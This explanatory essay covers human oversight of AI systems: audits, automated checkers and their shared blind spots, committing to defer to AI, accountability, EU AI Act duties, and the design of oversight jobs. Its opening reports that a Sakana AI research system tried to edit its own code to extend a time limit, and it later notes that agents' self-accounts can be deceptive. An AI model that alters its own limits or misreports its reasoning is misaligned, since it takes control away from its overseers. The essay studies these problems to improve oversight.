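People who make only the large decisions may not control the small ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from its plan or exceed its limits. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, the system tried to edit its own code to extend a time limit instead of making the experiment run faster. Limits therefore need to be enforced in a way the agent cannot change.

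Audits come too late for some kinds of harm. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and develops a fault that affects 1% of them. If the company audits it once a month, the fault will affect about 150 cases, on average, before the next audit. That may be acceptable if the company can reverse the decisions, but irreversible actions, such as deleting records or denying someone urgent treatment, need a check beforehand.

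The capability gap also affects large decisions. Deciding on a plan usually involves judgement calls, and the policy analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly followed the agent on those. Moving people to larger decisions gives them more time for each one, but doesn't ensure they will judge independently.

### Letting a machine check first

A machine can do the first check and pass only suspicious outputs to a person, much as Claude Code's classifier now does with commands. Errors can then be common enough among the outputs the person sees to make human review worthwhile again.

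Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a checking system flags 90% of the errors and 1% of the correct outputs. The table compares this system with one that has the same blind spots as the AI for half of the errors, so it misses all 50 of those and flags 90% of the rest.

| | No checker | Independent checker | Checker with shared blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs the reviewer reads | 10,000 | 189 | 144 |
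| Errors among them | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Share of them that are wrong | 1% | 48% | 31% |
| Errors in outputs nobody reads | 0 | 10 | 55 |

With the independent checker, nearly half of what the reviewer reads is wrong. In the simple model of effort, the pay per correct output needed for an effort of 0.8 falls from 80 to about 1.70. The reviewer should also find the work less monotonous, and should miss fewer errors now that errors are no longer rare. The checker can also restore some of the reviewer's knowledge if it points to the line of code or the missing source that makes an output suspicious. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the checker is right, and may defer to it instead of to the original AI.

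Shared blind spots are dangerous because the reviewer can't see them. A checker that misses more than half of the errors still appears to be doing its job when a third of the outputs it flags are wrong. Adding more checkers with the same blind spots would not catch those missed errors. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 0.1%, but three that share the AI's blind spots for half of the errors would together miss at least 50%.

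An employer can look for shared blind spots by having people examine a random sample of the outputs that the checker passed. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about one error if the checker is independent and between five and six if it shares half of the blind spots. This assumes that they can recognise the errors, which they may not. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, human testers rarely refused the ones the classifier had missed.

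Checks that work in a different way are therefore especially valuable. The plot of the flies' legs relies on how flies walk, and a program that runs the AI's code relies on what the code does, so neither depends on another language model's opinion. Passi and Singh also warn against asking an agent to audit itself, because its account of its own reasoning can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong.

### Committing in advance to defer

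In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk at Simon Fraser University, Himmelreich (2026) argues that human oversight can make decisions worse. People using AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice less when it would help them most. Telling them to overrule the AI only when they feel sure won't solve this, because they feel sure in the wrong cases.

Himmelreich compares such people to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Himmelreich argues that decision makers who know they misjudge difficulty should commit in advance to following the AI, and that if they don't, other people may make the commitment for them. The argument concerns systems that advise people on decisions and applies only in some situations.

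Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans are easy and 100 are hard. A radiologist is right on 99% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones, while an AI tool is right on 98% and 90%. Ideally, the radiologist would decide the easy scans and defer to the tool on the hard ones, which would give 19 errors. Always deferring would give 28. But if half of the hard scans look easy, the radiologist will decide those too, and the total will rise to 34. Always deferring gives fewer errors once the radiologist mistakes more than 30 of the 100 hard scans for easy ones.

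The case for committing to defer to the AI therefore depends on how often people misjudge difficulty, and on how much they add when they judge it well. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were overconfident, which supports Himmelreich's concern. But the policy that worked best there was a less drastic commitment to defer only when the AI is confident, which avoids relying on people's own sense of which cases are easy.

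Rare catastrophes are the best reason not to defer completely. An overseer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if they sometimes prevent a disaster. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accepts that people should often defer to AI but proposes checkpoints at which they look for reasons not to, such as signs that the system is working outside its domain. People who misjudge difficulty may misjudge these signs too. Checkpoints should work best when people are checking plain facts, such as whether the scan belongs to this patient or whether anyone has tested the tool on this type of scanner.

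Another reason to keep someone available is contestability, which means that people can challenge decisions made about them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for usually focusing on the person who operates the AI. Someone denied a loan may know a fact the AI didn't have, and needs to reach a person who can change the decision.

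With an appeals process, staff review only the decisions that people contest. If 2% of applicants appeal, staff can spend 50 times as long on each appeal as they could have spent on each application if they had reviewed them all. But appeals reveal only errors that someone notices and wants to correct. A patient won't know to appeal if the tool missed their bleed, and few people complain about a loan they should not have received.

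### Who takes the blame

Another objection to removing people is that nobody will be accountable for the decisions, but a person in the loop may be accountable only in name. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer absorbs the blame and so protects the organisations that built and deployed the system.

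Suppose an insurance company has a claims handler approve 240 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If the record for each decision takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 120 hours. When someone discovers a bad decision, the file shows that the handler approved it, although the employer set the quota and the vendor designed the record.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often beyond the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without scapegoating. Passi and Singh want employers to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat the work or contest its output before anyone relies on it. They also want employers to secure access to incident records before adopting a system, instead of depending on the vendor's goodwill afterwards.

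Committing in advance to defer to the tool could make accountability clearer. If a hospital openly decides that the tool's finding will stand, its managers must answer for that choice and the evidence behind it. A radiologist who had no power to overrule the tool should not have to answer for its mistakes. This works only if the managers accept that responsibility. If they still have the radiologist sign every report, they create a "moral crumple zone", in which the radiologist takes the blame for mistakes they had no power to prevent.

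### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit. Ordinary programming is not on the list, so most people who approve a coding agent's commands fall outside these rules.

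Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or override the output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act generally also requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately.

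According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used as instructed. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make certain decisions about them.

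These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set these dates:

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules cover systems in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore keep an older hiring tool without taking on these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

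The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that most technical standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the duties it covers. Without one, they have less guidance about what competent oversight means in practice.

A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, human involvement does not change how the Act classifies a system. Always deferring to a high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the output in any particular situation.

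The Act addresses some of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight better than others. The stop button and the requirement for authority give overseers causal power, and training and information help with epistemic access. For self-control, the Act offers mainly awareness of automation bias, although experiments have found that training and instructions do not prevent it. The Act contains little about whether overseers want to do the job well. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth criticises Article 14 for ignoring their motivation and what the work feels like. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2024) warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

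Employers may also comply only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A chart can show who holds the post, but not whether that person has time to read anything or has ever stopped the system.

### A post worth taking

A skilled person deciding whether to take an oversight post would want to know whether they can do it well and what it would lead to. Researchers have tested versions of several features that might make it attractive:

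| Feature | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | People made fewer corrections when flagging an error also meant typing in the right value |
| Time | Freelancers who researched each answer for about 20 minutes were no more accurate than the AI |
| Pay | A bonus for independent answers made people accept fewer AI suggestions, with little effect on accuracy |
| Status | Indirect, from comparing occupations |
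| Feedback on catches | Programmers fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results and 51% afterwards |
| Rotation | People monitored automation better after ten minutes of doing its task by hand |
| Career path | Reasoning from work-design theory |

These experiments measured how well people checked over periods of minutes to weeks, not whether anyone was more willing to take an oversight job or stay in it.

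Overseers with the authority to stop an AI system also need permission to be wrong. Suppose that stopping an agent costs 1,000 in lost work, and the disaster it might be causing would cost 1,000,000. The overseer should stop it whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. Close to that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. An employer that judges overseers by how often their stops turn out to be necessary will teach them not to stop the system.

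Reviewers can spend more time on each decision if a machine checks the outputs first. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 10,000 outputs would need 167 hours. With the independent checker in the earlier example, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of the 189 flagged outputs and finish in 47 hours. The freelancers' results suggest that this extra time will help only people who know how to use it.

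A higher salary may attract better candidates, but in the economic models it doesn't make them check more carefully unless the pay depends on checking. Bonuses for catching planted errors would tie pay to checking, though so far Yin and colleagues have tested them only on simulated reviewers. Comparing radiologists with translators can't show how much pay or status matters, because the two jobs differ in other ways.

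Status also depends on whom the overseer answers to. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should oversee an AI if they benefit when its output is approved. A programmer who approves an agent's commands to finish their own task fails this test, and so does a safety officer whose bonus depends on launching a product on time. Separating the roles makes it easier for the overseer to object, but they must still know the work well enough to object to the right things.

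Feedback has the most direct evidence behind it, and an employer can provide it with little effort by telling reviewers what happened after they flagged something. A radiologist who learns that a second scan confirmed a bleed they flagged can see that the checking mattered. When the AI rarely makes mistakes, such cases will be rare too, so the employer may need to add planted errors or past cases with known outcomes.

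Rotation could mean moving between oversight tasks or alternating between assisted and unassisted work. Changing tasks may relieve boredom, but only unassisted work preserves the original skill.

A career path would let reviewers who have learned how a system fails move on to investigating incidents, designing tests or setting limits for agents. According to work-design theory, those jobs should be more satisfying than approving outputs because they offer more variety and autonomy. Employers would still need to train people through ordinary unassisted work, or nobody would have the experience to fill the senior posts.
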